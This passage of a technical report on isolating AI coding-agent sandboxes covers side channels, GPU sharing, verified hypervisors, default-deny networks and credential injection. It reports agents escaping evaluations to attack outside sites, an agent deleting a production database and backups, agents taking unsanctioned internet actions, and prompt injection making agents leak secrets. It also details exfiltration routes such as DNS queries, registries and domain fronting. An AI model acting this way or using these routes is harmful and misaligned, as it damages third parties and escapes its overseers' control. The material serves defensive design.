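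The Linux developers' fix clears the branch predictor when the processor switches from the guest to the monitor. The researchers measured a slowdown of about 1% in common workloads. Guests that rely heavily on emulated devices slow down more, because each device request may require another switch to the monitor. An operator can also reduce the damage by keeping secrets out of the monitor's memory.

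L1TF Reloaded, from researchers at VU Amsterdam, combined two weaknesses to read another guest's memory on Google's cloud. One was an Intel flaw that the industry had considered dealt with since 2018. AWS said that the attack didn't put guest data on Nitro at risk and that customers didn't need to take any action, but this is AWS's judgement of its own system. More generally, two partial fixes may leave a gap between them, so an operator shouldn't treat an old processor flaw as closed merely because a patch exists.

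#### Sharing cores

Many server processors run two threads on each core at once, a feature called hyper-threading or simultaneous multithreading (SMT). The threads share the core's closest caches and much of its other machinery, which makes it a good place to spy on a neighbour. An operator has several options:

- switch SMT off, as Firecracker's maintainers recommend for hosts with untrusted guests
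- keep it on, but only let threads of the same tenant share a core at the same time, which Linux supports under the name core scheduling
- give each tenant its own cores
- give each tenant its own machine

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a version of the third option. AWS designed EC2, its virtual machine rental service, so that two customers' instances never share the first two levels of cache or threads on the same core. This rules out attacks that depend on sharing them. A dedicated machine goes further because it also keeps customers from sharing the larger cache and the connection to memory, which many cores share on most server chips.

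Giving each sandbox its own core is expensive because agents are idle most of the time. If 200 sandboxes each keep one thread busy 5% of the time, together they have enough work for 10 threads, or 5 cores with SMT on. With a dedicated core for each sandbox, the operator needs 200 cores, forty times as many, and few services could charge enough to cover that. A more realistic arrangement is to let tenants take turns on a core, never run two on it at once, and clear its caches and branch predictors between turns. Some risk remains from flaws that the clearing misses, but these are fewer and harder to exploit. A tenant with valuable data can pay for a dedicated host.

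### Graphics processors

Most coding agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere. Agents that train models or process video do need one, and the options for isolating a GPU are worse than those for ordinary processors.

With passthrough, the operator gives one guest an entire card and its driver, which confines driver flaws to that tenant. But the card can read and write memory without going through the processor's page tables, so the host needs a separate unit, the IOMMU, to restrict the card to its current guest's memory. If the IOMMU is missing or misconfigured, a tenant who controls the card can use it to read the rest of the machine's memory.

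Partitioning divides one GPU among several workloads. NVIDIA's version is called MIG, and AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* explains that each partition has its own memory, computing units and memory bandwidth. That protects the data on the GPU fairly well, but containers on the same host still share the driver. The software around the driver can also fail. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit for GPU containers that let a malicious container take over the host.

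Time-sharing is the weakest way to share a GPU, because workloads take turns on the whole card with no hardware partition between them. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the manual for its gVisor-based service, tells customers not to use time-sharing for sandboxed workloads because it doesn't fully isolate the GPU between them. The manual also warns that gVisor doesn't protect against all flaws in NVIDIA's driver, although it still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel. An operator who relies on gVisor therefore has a weaker boundary for GPU tenants than for other tenants.

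A GPU's memory may also still hold one tenant's data when another takes over, unless something erases it. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that programs on some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm could read data left by an earlier program in a small area of fast memory, including parts of a language model's answers. Those programs shared a GPU on one machine, but the same kind of leak would be worse between customers.

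The operator therefore has to reset the card and erase its memory before each handover. Erasing may not be enough if the previous tenant could change the card's firmware (the permanent software that runs on it), so the card should accept only firmware with a valid signature. If a reset fails, which does happen, the safe response is to take the card out of service until someone has checked it.

### Designs that go further

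Hardening makes a large body of code harder to attack. Four newer designs aim to rely on less of that code, or to prove properties of the rest.

| Design | What it proves or removes | What the operator still trusts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Proves that one guest can't read or change another's private data through the verified operations | The processor, the Rust compiler and the unverified operations | In use on AWS's Graviton5 machines |
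| pKVM | Removes the host kernel's access to protected guests' memory | A small hypervisor, the processor and its firmware | In use on Android devices |
| Nitro Sandboxes | Removes the kernel shared by workloads on one rented machine | The Nitro hypervisor and hardware | Available on AWS since November 2026 |
| Airlock | Removes the host and the agent's kernel from the enforcement of policy | Arm's firmware and a second virtual machine | Research prototype |

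#### Nitro Isolation Engine: a proof about a small layer

The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that runs beneath the rest of AWS's hypervisor. It controls the hardware features that isolate customers, mainly the second translation table described earlier (Mulligan, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, 2025). The rest of the hypervisor can change these features' settings only through the engine. If an attacker took over the rest of the hypervisor, the engine should still block attempts to map one customer's memory into another's guest.

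AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust so that its engineers could formally verify it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not only the inputs somebody thought to test. The team used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 in 2026.

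The proof shows that the verified operations behave as specified, finish, and never crash or misuse memory. It also establishes two properties that matter to tenants. Integrity means that operations on one guest leave another guest's private data unchanged. Confidentiality means that if two runs of the system differ only in a secret inside one guest, an observer outside that guest sees the same thing in both runs, apart from information that the specification permits the guest to release.

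The formal proof for AWS's Nitro hypervisor covers one component, and only part of what that component does, so Saidi, an AWS vice president, overstates somewhat in calling Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The proof covers the core operations for creating, running and removing virtual machines, power management, and some fault handling. According to Chong and colleagues, it doesn't yet cover the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Much of a hypervisor's complexity is in handling devices and interrupts, so this gap matters, though AWS intends to fill it.

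Even with full coverage, the proof would have other limits. It assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, but hardware can have flaws, as VMScape showed. A proof about the values that a program stores also doesn't rule out leaks through timing, unless the engineers include timing in their model. If the specification allows a guest to reveal too much, the program can meet it and still leak. The proof also doesn't cover the firmware on the Nitro cards.

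Even so, the proof is the strongest published evidence for any hypervisor used in agent hosting. It rules out whole classes of mistakes in the code where a failure would do the most damage. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until then, outsiders have to trust AWS that the specification requires the right properties.

#### pKVM: a host kernel that can't read its guests

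In ordinary KVM, the host's Linux kernel can read every guest's memory, so a flaw anywhere in that kernel may expose every guest. Google built protected KVM, or pKVM, for Android to change this. A small part of KVM keeps the processor's highest ordinary privilege level, and the rest of the host kernel moves down a level. The small part then gives the host kernel its own translation table, which omits the memory of protected guests.

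The host kernel still schedules the guests and can refuse to run them, but it can't read their protected memory. On a server built this way, a flaw like PwnEscape could still reveal the host's own data, but not the protected memory of other tenants.

In August 2025 Google announced that pKVM had passed an evaluation at level 5, the highest level of SESIP, a certification scheme for connected devices. Experts try to break the system during this evaluation, so it provides a different kind of evidence from the Isolation Engine's proofs. Google designed pKVM for phones with one owner. Its architecture would suit shared servers, but certification on a phone is little evidence of how well a server version would withstand thousands of hostile guests.

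#### Nitro Sandboxes: AWS's boundary around each workload

The Nitro hypervisor separates AWS's customers from one another. Until recently, it did not separate the agents that a company ran for its own customers in containers on one rented AWS machine. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) reports that AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026. The feature gives each container workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel, at no charge beyond the rented capacity. Customers of Amazon's Kubernetes service turn it on with one setting.

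Vaughan-Nichols explains that a sandbox runs beside the rented machine, not inside it. The rented machine starts the sandbox and supplies its processor time and memory, while the Nitro hypervisor keeps the two separate. This avoids the slowness of running one virtual machine inside another and the hardware requirement that makes Kata Containers awkward on AWS. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes the sandboxes as Firecracker microVMs, which Vaughan-Nichols doesn't mention. A buyer should ask AWS which monitor handles a sandbox's devices and where it runs, because a guest can attack the monitor too.

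Of the two modes, isolated mode protects the rented machine and the other workloads from a hostile sandbox, and confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the machine's administrators. Confidential mode uses attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software a machine started with so that someone elsewhere can check it. AWS's key service releases a decryption key only if the statement matches what the customer expects.

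InfoQ lists three limits that matter for agents: no GPU passthrough, at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the computing power on machines with SMT. The 1,000 idle sandboxes from the earlier memory calculation would therefore need at least 200 virtual processors. The lost computing power probably comes from leaving one thread of each core unused to protect against side-channel attacks. The amount of work done should fall by less than half, since two busy threads on one core slow each other down.

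The limit of five also suggests that several sandboxes take turns on the same processor. AWS promises that its customers never share a core, but a software company that rents one machine to run agents for a hundred of its own customers counts as a single AWS customer. Those hundred may therefore still be exposed to side channels between turns. Separating them further would mean renting more machines.

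Nitro has been in use since 2017, which Vaughan-Nichols gives as the reason "you can trust it". That record is good evidence for the older hypervisor but weaker evidence for the new code that starts and manages sandboxes. The Isolation Engine's proofs apply only to Graviton5 machines. The hypervisor blocks movement between workloads through memory and the kernel, but Cross credits the sandboxes with blocking such movement altogether. If the network allows connections between two sandboxes, a hijacked agent in one can still connect to the other.

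#### Airlock: putting the guard in a second virtual machine

In Red Hat's combined test, OpenShell shared a guest kernel with the agent it was restricting. Enforcing the rules on the host avoids that weakness, but the guest must then send its requests to the host, which exposes more host code to attack. Abdollahi and colleagues, of Imperial College London and Microsoft, propose enforcing the rules in a third place.

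Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and the guard in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host as well as from other guests. The agent's machine can reach the outside only through a virtual file system and a message channel. Both lead to the guard's machine, so even an agent with full control of its own kernel must go through the guard. For each file or connection the agent requests, the guard checks the policy, carries out the request if allowed, and keeps a log.

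The two machines exchange data through memory that the host can't read. Airlock's changes to the processor's firmware also let the machines notify each other without involving the host, which cut the time for a signal and its reply from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. The agent's machine can still make the host emulate some accesses to device settings, so Airlock reduces the guest's access to the host but doesn't eliminate it.

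The speed tests compared Airlock with NVIDIA's OpenShell running in a single confidential virtual machine, on 12 agent tasks with six runs each.

| Measurement | One machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Local work, without the model or remote tools | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Whole task with a tamper-proof log | Not tested | 95.0 s |

Local work took a third longer under Airlock, but users would see tasks take only about 7% longer, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The 7% figure is rough, since the number of steps an agent took varied between runs, and disk-heavy tasks finished slightly sooner under Airlock. The comparison also leaves out the overhead of using a confidential virtual machine.

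Abdollahi and colleagues report that file-system performance fell by less than 15%, but this excludes writes that must be saved to disk immediately. For those, throughput fell by 35% and each write took 2.5 times as long. Databases write this way, so tests of a database application would run more slowly for an agent. The message channel also carried 51 to 70% less data per second than a direct connection within one machine.

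These are estimates because no processor with the Arm features that Airlock needs was on sale when the team built it. They checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the features in software.

Airlock's security depends on the guard's machine, which runs its own Linux kernel and must process requests written by a hostile agent. A flaw in the guard's file service or network code could give the agent control of the policy. Log entries already sent to an outside ledger would survive and help investigators, but they wouldn't bring the data back. Airlock doesn't guarantee protection against physical attacks, attacks that only stop the service, or misuse of sites that the policy permits, and some hidden channels between the agent and a cooperating host remain.

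Attestation has a similar limit in both Airlock and Nitro Sandboxes. It can show a customer that the guard started with the expected software and settings, but Abdollahi and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the agent is honest or whether somebody has taken over the software since it started. For an agent that runs for days, an operator would want to repeat the check and restart the machines from a clean state from time to time, because a repeated check still only shows how a machine started.

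## What should an agent's network allow by default?

The safest starting point is default deny, a policy that blocks every destination until somebody allows it. A separate kernel and a hardened hypervisor don't replace this policy, because they don't control which outside machines an agent may contact. Default deny is easy to write down but harder to apply, because a machine has more ways out than its owner usually remembers and a coding agent needs part of the internet to do its job.

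### Harm without an escape

Data theft is the clearest example. In Red Hat's July test, the container with its own kernel still leaked its secrets. Red Hat ran the leaking command directly in each container, without a model, assuming that the model's own caution had already failed. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that reads text from strangers. Red Hat cites research Microsoft published in June 2026, in which instructions hidden in pull requests (proposed changes to a project) could make automated agents leak secrets.

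An attacker can also keep control of a hijacked agent. One planted instruction can make the agent run a program that repeatedly fetches commands from the attacker's server and sends back the results, for as long as the sandbox lasts. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't prevent this, because the program opens the connection from inside the sandbox.

Sometimes the victims have no link to the operator, such as the organisations that Claude compromised when Anthropic's evaluations were left connected to the internet.

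Even on a closed network, an agent has to send data to its model. Anthropic points out that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads still leave the machine, because isolation doesn't change what the model receives. In a hosted service where the harness is separate from the sandbox, the harness connects to the model, so the sandbox doesn't need that connection.

### Building a closed network

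The operator begins by removing every route out of the sandbox except one to a gateway, an outside proxy that decides whether to allow each connection. A microVM can run without a network card and connect to the gateway over vsock, as Ghosh's Tracekit Box does. A container can run with no network and reach a proxy on the host through a single socket file. For cloud machines, Anthropic suggests a private subnet with no internet gateway, plus firewall rules that allow traffic only to the proxy.

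After this step, the proxy variable still helps programs find the proxy, but the restriction no longer depends on it. A program that ignores the variable has no other route, so its connection fails. According to Anthropic, plain ssh and most database drivers fail this way in Claude Code's sandbox, even when the user has allowed the host. If the operator skips this step, every later rule applies only to programs that use the proxy.

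Everything then depends on the gateway. In July, a flaw in OpenAI's proxy let its models out to attack Hugging Face. A gateway should therefore be secured as carefully as a virtual machine monitor, with few privileges and quick patching. It should also run outside the agent's kernel, which was the weak point when Red Hat ran OpenShell inside a guest. NVIDIA now describes an outer network fence around OpenShell's proxy. That should help if sandboxed code bypasses the proxy, provided the fence doesn't rely on the same kernel.

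If a gateway stops working, the agent should lose network access. Tracekit Box refuses every connection if the program that decides which connections to allow stops responding. By contrast, if a required part of Claude Code's sandbox is missing, it runs commands without a sandbox by default, unless someone has configured it to exit.

Ghosh describes what Box's gateway does when a program in the guest asks for a host on the allowlist:

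1. The gateway looks up the host's address itself and refuses it if it is private or internal.
2. A separate signing program, which the agent can't reach, decides on the connection and records the decision.
3. The gateway connects to the exact address it checked.
4. If the connection uses TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, the gateway reads the opening message and checks that it names the host the program asked for. Only then does it forward any data.

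The DNS lookup in the first step is easy to overlook, but it can leak data even if the agent never connects to the domain. DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, passes each query along until it reaches a server for that domain, so data placed in the name can reach the domain's owner. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a network filter did not cover DNS, and that an agent in a training sandbox used the gap to reach an outside chatbot.

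Box's guests can't make DNS queries. If a guest asks for a host that is not on the allowlist, the gateway looks it up only after the signing program and then a person have approved it, because the lookup alone could leak information. According to Docker's *Local policy*, Docker Sandboxes blocks the ping protocol and UDP, which most DNS queries use, and no policy rule can unblock either.

The owner of a domain can also change its address between the gateway's check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. Box avoids this by connecting to the address it checked. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the equivalent check in the company's coding agent, Codex, "best-effort". It advises operators who expect hostile DNS to enforce their rules at a lower layer as well.

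Internal addresses need a separate rule. Most clouds run a metadata service at a fixed local address, where a virtual machine can collect its settings and often temporary credentials. An agent that reaches this service may obtain the operator's credentials. Other internal addresses lead to databases and administration pages whose only protection is that outsiders can't reach them. The gateway has to check the address that a domain name resolves to, because even a name on the allowlist can point to an internal machine.

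Products have closed this gap only recently and to different degrees. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to a metadata service, but it still allows names that resolve to a private company network. This suits a developer who needs the company's intranet, but it would be wrong on a shared host, where the private network belongs to the operator. microsandbox, which makes and hosts microVM sandboxes, blocks private and metadata addresses by default, and customers of its hosted service can't lift the block.

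Sandboxes should also have no network path to one another. Developers often run test servers without passwords, and an agent in another sandbox could read or change their data. Box gets this separation by giving its guests no network card. An operator who gives guests ordinary virtual cards must block traffic between guests on the host and apply each customer's allowlist only to that customer. Even then, sandboxes can influence one another through a shared service, such as the package cache where agents left instructions.

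Finally, the gateway should log every decision somewhere the agent can't alter. Without a log, an operator who discovers a leak can't tell which customers it affected, and also misses refused connections, which may be the earliest sign of a hijacked agent. One demonstration run of Box produced 102 signed records, 46 of them decisions. Box records at most 20 of its own refusals a second and only counts the rest, so an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden host can't fill the log.

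In all three of the 2026 incidents, the network was less restricted than the company had intended. A written policy is therefore weak evidence of what a sandbox can reach, and operators should test the network from inside. Box's automated tests, for instance, start a real microVM and try to reach the metadata address. A hosting company could run a short probe in each new sandbox that tries to reach a forbidden site, the metadata address and a neighbouring sandbox, and to make a direct DNS query. If any attempt succeeds, the company would withhold the sandbox from the agent. Such a probe would have caught the open network in Anthropic's evaluations and probably the gap in OpenAI's DNS filter, but it would not have found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's proxy.

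### Filtering by address, name or request

An allowlist can consist of network addresses, hostnames or rules about individual requests. Each lets the gateway inspect more of the traffic than the one before, but takes more resources to run.

Address filtering works for every program and protocol, and an ordinary firewall can do it. But large sites change their addresses, and many unrelated sites share a single address. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a post by the security vendor Formal, examines the firewall in a template for running Claude Code in a container. The firewall allows traffic to the addresses of a package registry, GitHub and several other services, but cannot inspect what the agent does there. OpenAI describes the firewall in its own sample container as a starting point, and tells users who depend on it to add protection against changing and hostile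 DNS answers.

Most products filter by hostname, which fits the way people think about sites, but the gateway doesn't verify the name it receives from the client. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default and decides what to allow based on the hostname the client supplies. Code in the sandbox can therefore potentially reach hosts outside the allowlist through domain fronting, in which the name on the outside of an encrypted connection differs from the site requested inside it. Anthropic concludes that its sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". Users who need a stronger guarantee have to supply a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

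Box doesn't seem to prevent domain fronting completely, although Ghosh lists it among the weaknesses that Box closes. Box compares the requested host with the name in the TLS opening message, so it catches a mismatch between them. On connections that Box doesn't decrypt, it would miss a different name inside the encryption.

With request filtering, usually called TLS inspection, the gateway decrypts each request, applies its rules and re-encrypts it before passing it on. The gateway can then distinguish reading from writing, because web requests begin with a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it. NVIDIA uses this in the baseline policy of NemoClaw, its package for running agents such as OpenClaw inside OpenShell. The policy lets one program fetch from a package registry but not publish to it.

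Inspection has several costs:

- The operator must install the gateway's certificate in every sandbox, and programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates may reject it.
- Some tools need further exceptions. Anthropic says that the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail certificate checks in its macOS sandbox. Its fix for users with an inspecting proxy is a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`.
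- Some kinds of traffic stop working. On the hosts it decrypts for credential handling, Box refuses WebSockets (long-lived two-way connections) and partial downloads.
- The gateway sees passwords and private data in readable form, so an attacker who takes it over gains far more. Box limits the damage by issuing a certificate that is valid only for the hosts it has to read.

Decrypting traffic also doesn't filter it unless the proxy has rules to apply to the contents. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that the proxy can insert credentials, but Anthropic says the setting adds no content filtering.

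| Filter | What the gateway sees | What still gets out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Address and port | Traffic to any site at an allowed address | Keeping the addresses current |
| Hostname | The name that the program supplies | Anything sent to an allowed name, and possibly other sites through domain fronting | Tools that ignore the proxy fail |
| Decrypted request | Method, path and content | Data disguised as a permitted request | Certificates, broken tools and a gateway that can read everything |

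OpenShell's policy can also name the program that makes the connection, as well as the destination and port, so that only the package manager can reach the registry. This stops a stray script, but it does little more than slow a hijacked agent with a shell, which can run the permitted program itself.

A sensible compromise for a hosted service is to filter most traffic by hostname and decrypt only the connections where the difference between reading and writing matters, such as those to code hosts and registries.

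### Allowed sites are also exits

An allowlist controls which sites an agent can send data to, but those sites may store the data or pass it on. GitHub is the usual example. An agent may need it to download a library, but an attacker can open an account there, and a rule that allows the whole domain covers the attacker's projects as well as the customer's. Docker warns that agents could use user-generated content on broad domains to take data out, and Formal specifically mentions public snippets on GitHub. NVIDIA leaves GitHub out of its baseline, so operators whose agents need it have to add it.

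Agents mostly download from package registries, but most registries also accept uploads, so a gateway that filters only by name would let an agent publish a package containing private files. Limiting the agent to GET requests prevents publishing, but the agent still chooses some of the text in each request and could include private data in it. Ghosh warns that the standard proxy for Go packages fetches on the caller's behalf and can relay data from the workspace to other servers.

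Rate limits protect large collections of data but not secrets. Suppose a gateway permits ten requests a minute to a registry, and each can carry 1,000 bytes of chosen text. A 50 MB codebase would take about 83 hours to leak at that rate of 600 KB an hour, which gives the operator time to notice. A 32-byte encryption key would leak in the first request, so secrets are safer if they never enter the sandbox.

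An operator can close most of the registry route by running a private mirror, a copy of the packages that customers need. The mirror should accept no uploads and download from the public registry on its own schedule, not in response to an agent's request. It requires storage and delays access to new packages. In the hosted version of Codex, OpenAI instead installs dependencies during a setup phase with network access, and the agent then starts work offline by default. This works well when the project already lists its dependencies, but less well when the agent needs another one partway through a task.

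### What current products allow

Vendors' documentation shows no agreement on the right default. In the table below, the dates refer to the documentation, and the last two rows cover hosted services.

| Product | Default | How a user can widen or narrow it | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Off; once on, it allows no sites and asks about each new one | Approve sites, or set a strict allowlist that refuses others without asking | Anthropic, October 2026 |
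| Codex on the user's machine | No network for commands | Turn the network on, then turn on a proxy to limit it | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Docker Sandboxes | None; the user must choose Open, Balanced or Locked Down | Add rules for particular sites | Docker, August 2026 |
| OpenShell | Denies everything | Add entries for destination, port and program | NVIDIA, undated; Red Hat reported the same default in July 2026 |
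| microsandbox | Allows the public internet; blocks private and metadata addresses | Reduce access to an allowlist or to nothing | microsandbox, November 2026 |
| Codex cloud | Network during setup; none while the agent works | Allow listed sites or the whole internet | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Docker's cloud sandboxes | Deny everything for new accounts; older accounts keep full access | Add rules to the account's policy | Docker, August 2026 |

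Claude Code's empty allowlist is strict, but it applies only if the user turns on the sandbox. Even then, in the mode that skips permission prompts, sandboxed commands can reach any host the user hasn't denied, unless a strict allowlist is in force. People are most likely to choose this mode when nobody is watching the agent, which is when the restriction matters most. Claude's own web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox under its own rules, so an operator has to restrict it separately.

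Codex is safer at first because it keeps the network off by default, but one setting opens the entire network. A separate proxy setting, also off by default, limits commands to listed sites. A user who turns on the network to install one package and doesn't know about the proxy gives commands access to every site. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer configuration system, still in beta in July 2026, that also keeps the network off by default. When its domain policy is in use and the user has listed no domains, the system blocks them all.

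Hosted Codex lets users turn internet access on or off for each environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three allowlist options for when access is on: an empty list, a preset list of sites that developers commonly use for dependencies, and no restriction. Users can also limit the agent to HTTP methods that don't normally change anything on the server. This design is better than a single switch because users who need packages have an obvious alternative to allowing the whole internet.

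Docker asks local users to choose a network policy from a menu, with Balanced initially selected. Balanced denies traffic by default and permits common development sites. Users of Docker's cloud service can wrongly assume that the policy they chose applies. According to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*, rules a user added locally don't follow a sandbox that moves to the cloud. Adding Balanced to an account that already has the Open policy doesn't restrict access, because Open's rule still allows every destination.

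microsandbox's default protects its own network and its customers' cloud credentials, but not the customers' data or third parties. All three harms described earlier remain possible until the customer adds an allowlist. As a default for code from strangers, it is the weakest of the hosted or shareable designs in the table, despite having a separate kernel for every sandbox.

A restricted network is at least workable for ordinary coding. OpenAI says its own staff's Codex can reach expected destinations, is blocked from some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. But OpenAI gives no figures on how often this blocks legitimate work, and a company can manage one allowlist for its own engineers more easily than a host can manage access for thousands of unrelated customers.

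### Do agents need the open web?

The main objection to default deny is that coding agents look up error messages, read documentation and try libraries that nobody predicted they would need. If the network blocks these requests, the agent may stall or write code from outdated knowledge, and its user may turn the restrictions off. An operator can accommodate these requests without allowing all traffic, though every method has tradeoffs.

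#### Allowlists for each task

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, part of the guidebook mentioned earlier, describes a trial in which every project starts with Docker's Balanced profile. A small file kept with the project's code lists any other sites to allow. Colleagues see each new site when they review the change, whereas rules that an engineer types on one machine tend to accumulate unseen. The guidebook calls the practice provisional and acknowledges that an agent can still misuse a listed site.

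Claude Code can narrow access further, to a single command. In its automatic mode, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and a separate model reviews the list together with the command. If the reviewer approves, those hosts are open to that command only. This removes most of the waiting, but the reviewer is also a model and can misjudge.

With per-task lists, an agent can't reach an unlisted site until someone or something approves it. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes prompting an operator in real time whenever an agent tries an unlisted destination. This is reasonable for one developer with one agent. But suppose a service has 1,000 active sandboxes, each requests three new sites an hour, and a person needs 20 seconds to decide on each request. The decisions would take nearly 17 hours of staff time every hour, so a hosted service would have to pass each request to the customer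 or refuse it by default.

#### Reading through a broker

The agent can also ask a broker, a service outside the sandbox, to fetch pages for it. The broker accepts only read requests and returns text. By default, Codex's web search instead answers from an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. An attacker's site then receives no request at the time of the search, so the agent can't pass it data that way.

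With this method, the agent can't read fresh pages, use sites that require a login, or do anything that needs interaction, such as testing a web form. The method also protects less against prompt injection than against data theft. OpenAI says the index reduces exposure to malicious live pages but tells users to treat the results as untrusted. For the same reason, Anthropic has Claude Code summarise search results instead of passing on the raw text. If the broker fetches live pages, each address it requests can carry data out, so the broker needs its own limits.

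#### Browsing in a separate sandbox

The most thorough option uses two sandboxes, adapting Wang and Zheng's idea of splitting a task into stages. One runs a browsing agent with wide access to the web but no private files. The other runs a working agent that holds the source code, has a closed network, and receives only text from the browsing agent.

Using two agents requires a second sandbox. The browsing agent can't see the code it is researching, so it depends on the question it receives. That question can leak private information, such as a customer's name or the address of an internal server in an error message. The browsing agent's answer can also carry planted instructions back to the other agent.

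Separation protects the tenant's data but not third parties, because the browsing agent can still attack the sites it can reach. An operator who chooses this design should therefore also use a read-only broker and keep internal and metadata addresses blocked, even if a customer asks for access.

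## Which secrets, files and state must stay out of the sandbox?

A sandbox with its own kernel, a hardened hypervisor and a closed network can still fail because of something the operator put inside it. Operators add credentials so that an agent can use other services, and share directories so that it can work on a project. Each addition gives the agent some power outside the sandbox, which it can use without exploiting a flaw.

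### What operators put inside

The Replit agent deleted a database using access it already had, and an agent with a powerful cloud key can do the same. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. In May 2026, the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

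Keys also get into the sandbox by accident. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and lists files to remove first, including `.env` files (project settings, often with passwords), saved Git passwords, cloud login files and private keys. The Git history needs the same check, because a deleted key is still in the older versions.

Sharing a container-management socket is worse, because it effectively makes the agent an administrator of the host. Docker normally runs a background service with administrator rights on the host, and programs send it commands through a file called a socket. Developers sometimes share this socket with a container so that a program inside can build or start other containers. But any program that can use the socket can also request a new container with full access to the host. An agent that has to build containers should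 have its own copy of Docker inside a microVM, as in Docker Sandboxes.

A writable host directory lets an agent change files that programs outside the sandbox will later run. Git runs certain scripts when someone commits a change, code editors run tasks listed in a project's settings, and build servers follow workflow files stored with the code. If a hijacked agent edits one of these files, its commands run outside the sandbox with the permissions of whichever user or server runs them.

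Tracekit Box avoids this because the agent edits only a copy of the project, without known credential files or Git's own data. When the patch comes back, Box refuses changes to any file on a list of sensitive files unless the user explicitly allows them. The list includes build workflows, editor tasks and settings for the next run. NVIDIA also has a rule against agents writing to configuration files.

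No such list can be complete, because ordinary source code also runs later. A developer who accepts a harmless-looking patch and runs the tests on a laptop executes the agent's code outside the sandbox. The tests should therefore also run in a sandbox, at least until somebody has read the patch.

### A placeholder in place of the key

Agents often need to use services that require a credential. With credential injection, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to the agent's requests. Ghosh describes how Box does this for a GitHub token:

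1. The operator gives Box the token on the host, and names the exact sites that may receive it and the one header (a labelled line at the top of a web request) that may carry it.
2. Box puts a placeholder in the sandbox, made up of `tkbox_GH_` and 32 hexadecimal digits.
3. A program in the sandbox sends a request to GitHub, using the placeholder as if it were the token.
4. The proxy checks the destination and the header, replaces the placeholder with the real token, and forwards the request.
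5. If GitHub's reply repeats the token, the proxy masks it before the reply enters the sandbox.

If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt connections to sites with no assigned secret, so the placeholder could leave through one of those, but it would be useless to whoever received it. Box also won't start if a project file contains the real token.

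Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks of Box on a machine with KVM, and all passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the microVM. In one check, a test server received the real secret while the sandbox held only the placeholder. In another, a program sent the placeholder in the wrong header and the proxy blocked it. In a separate demonstration with a real GitHub token, the log recorded one use of the token but not the token itself.

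Each check covers one typical case, so Ghosh also tested Box by fuzzing, or feeding a program many malformed inputs. Fuzzing found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh reports that all nine are fixed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the correct site appeared in the log.

These results are good evidence that the design works in normal use, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because nobody has yet put a capable agent in Box and told it to steal a key. Ghosh also hasn't measured how much the proxy slows requests. The six flaws in about 4,600 lines of code suggest that operators should treat such a proxy as part of the trusted computing base.

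Injection is an isolation boundary against theft of the key, but masking the replies mostly just makes theft harder. The proxy recognises the key in five forms, including plain text and common encodings, so a site that returned it in some other form would reveal it to the agent. Operators should therefore assign secrets only to sites that don't repeat them in their replies.

Box keeps the real secrets on the same host as the sandbox, so a flaw like PwnEscape, which let guests read the host's memory, could expose them. A service with many tenants would do better to run the proxy on a separate machine.

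Box's method also works only for credentials sent in a web header. It doesn't cover database connections, ssh, or services such as Amazon's cloud, where the client normally uses its secret key to sign each request and never sends the key itself. For those, a program outside the sandbox has to make the signature or the whole request. Anthropic suggests this for Git. The agent sends its commands to a tool that passes them to a Git proxy on the host, and the proxy logs in.

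### The confused deputy

Credential injection stops an agent from stealing a key, but not from using it. An agent with access to a GitHub token through Box can do anything on GitHub that the token permits, whether or not its user wanted that.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public project. They didn't have to escape the sandbox, because they could already do more than they were supposed to.

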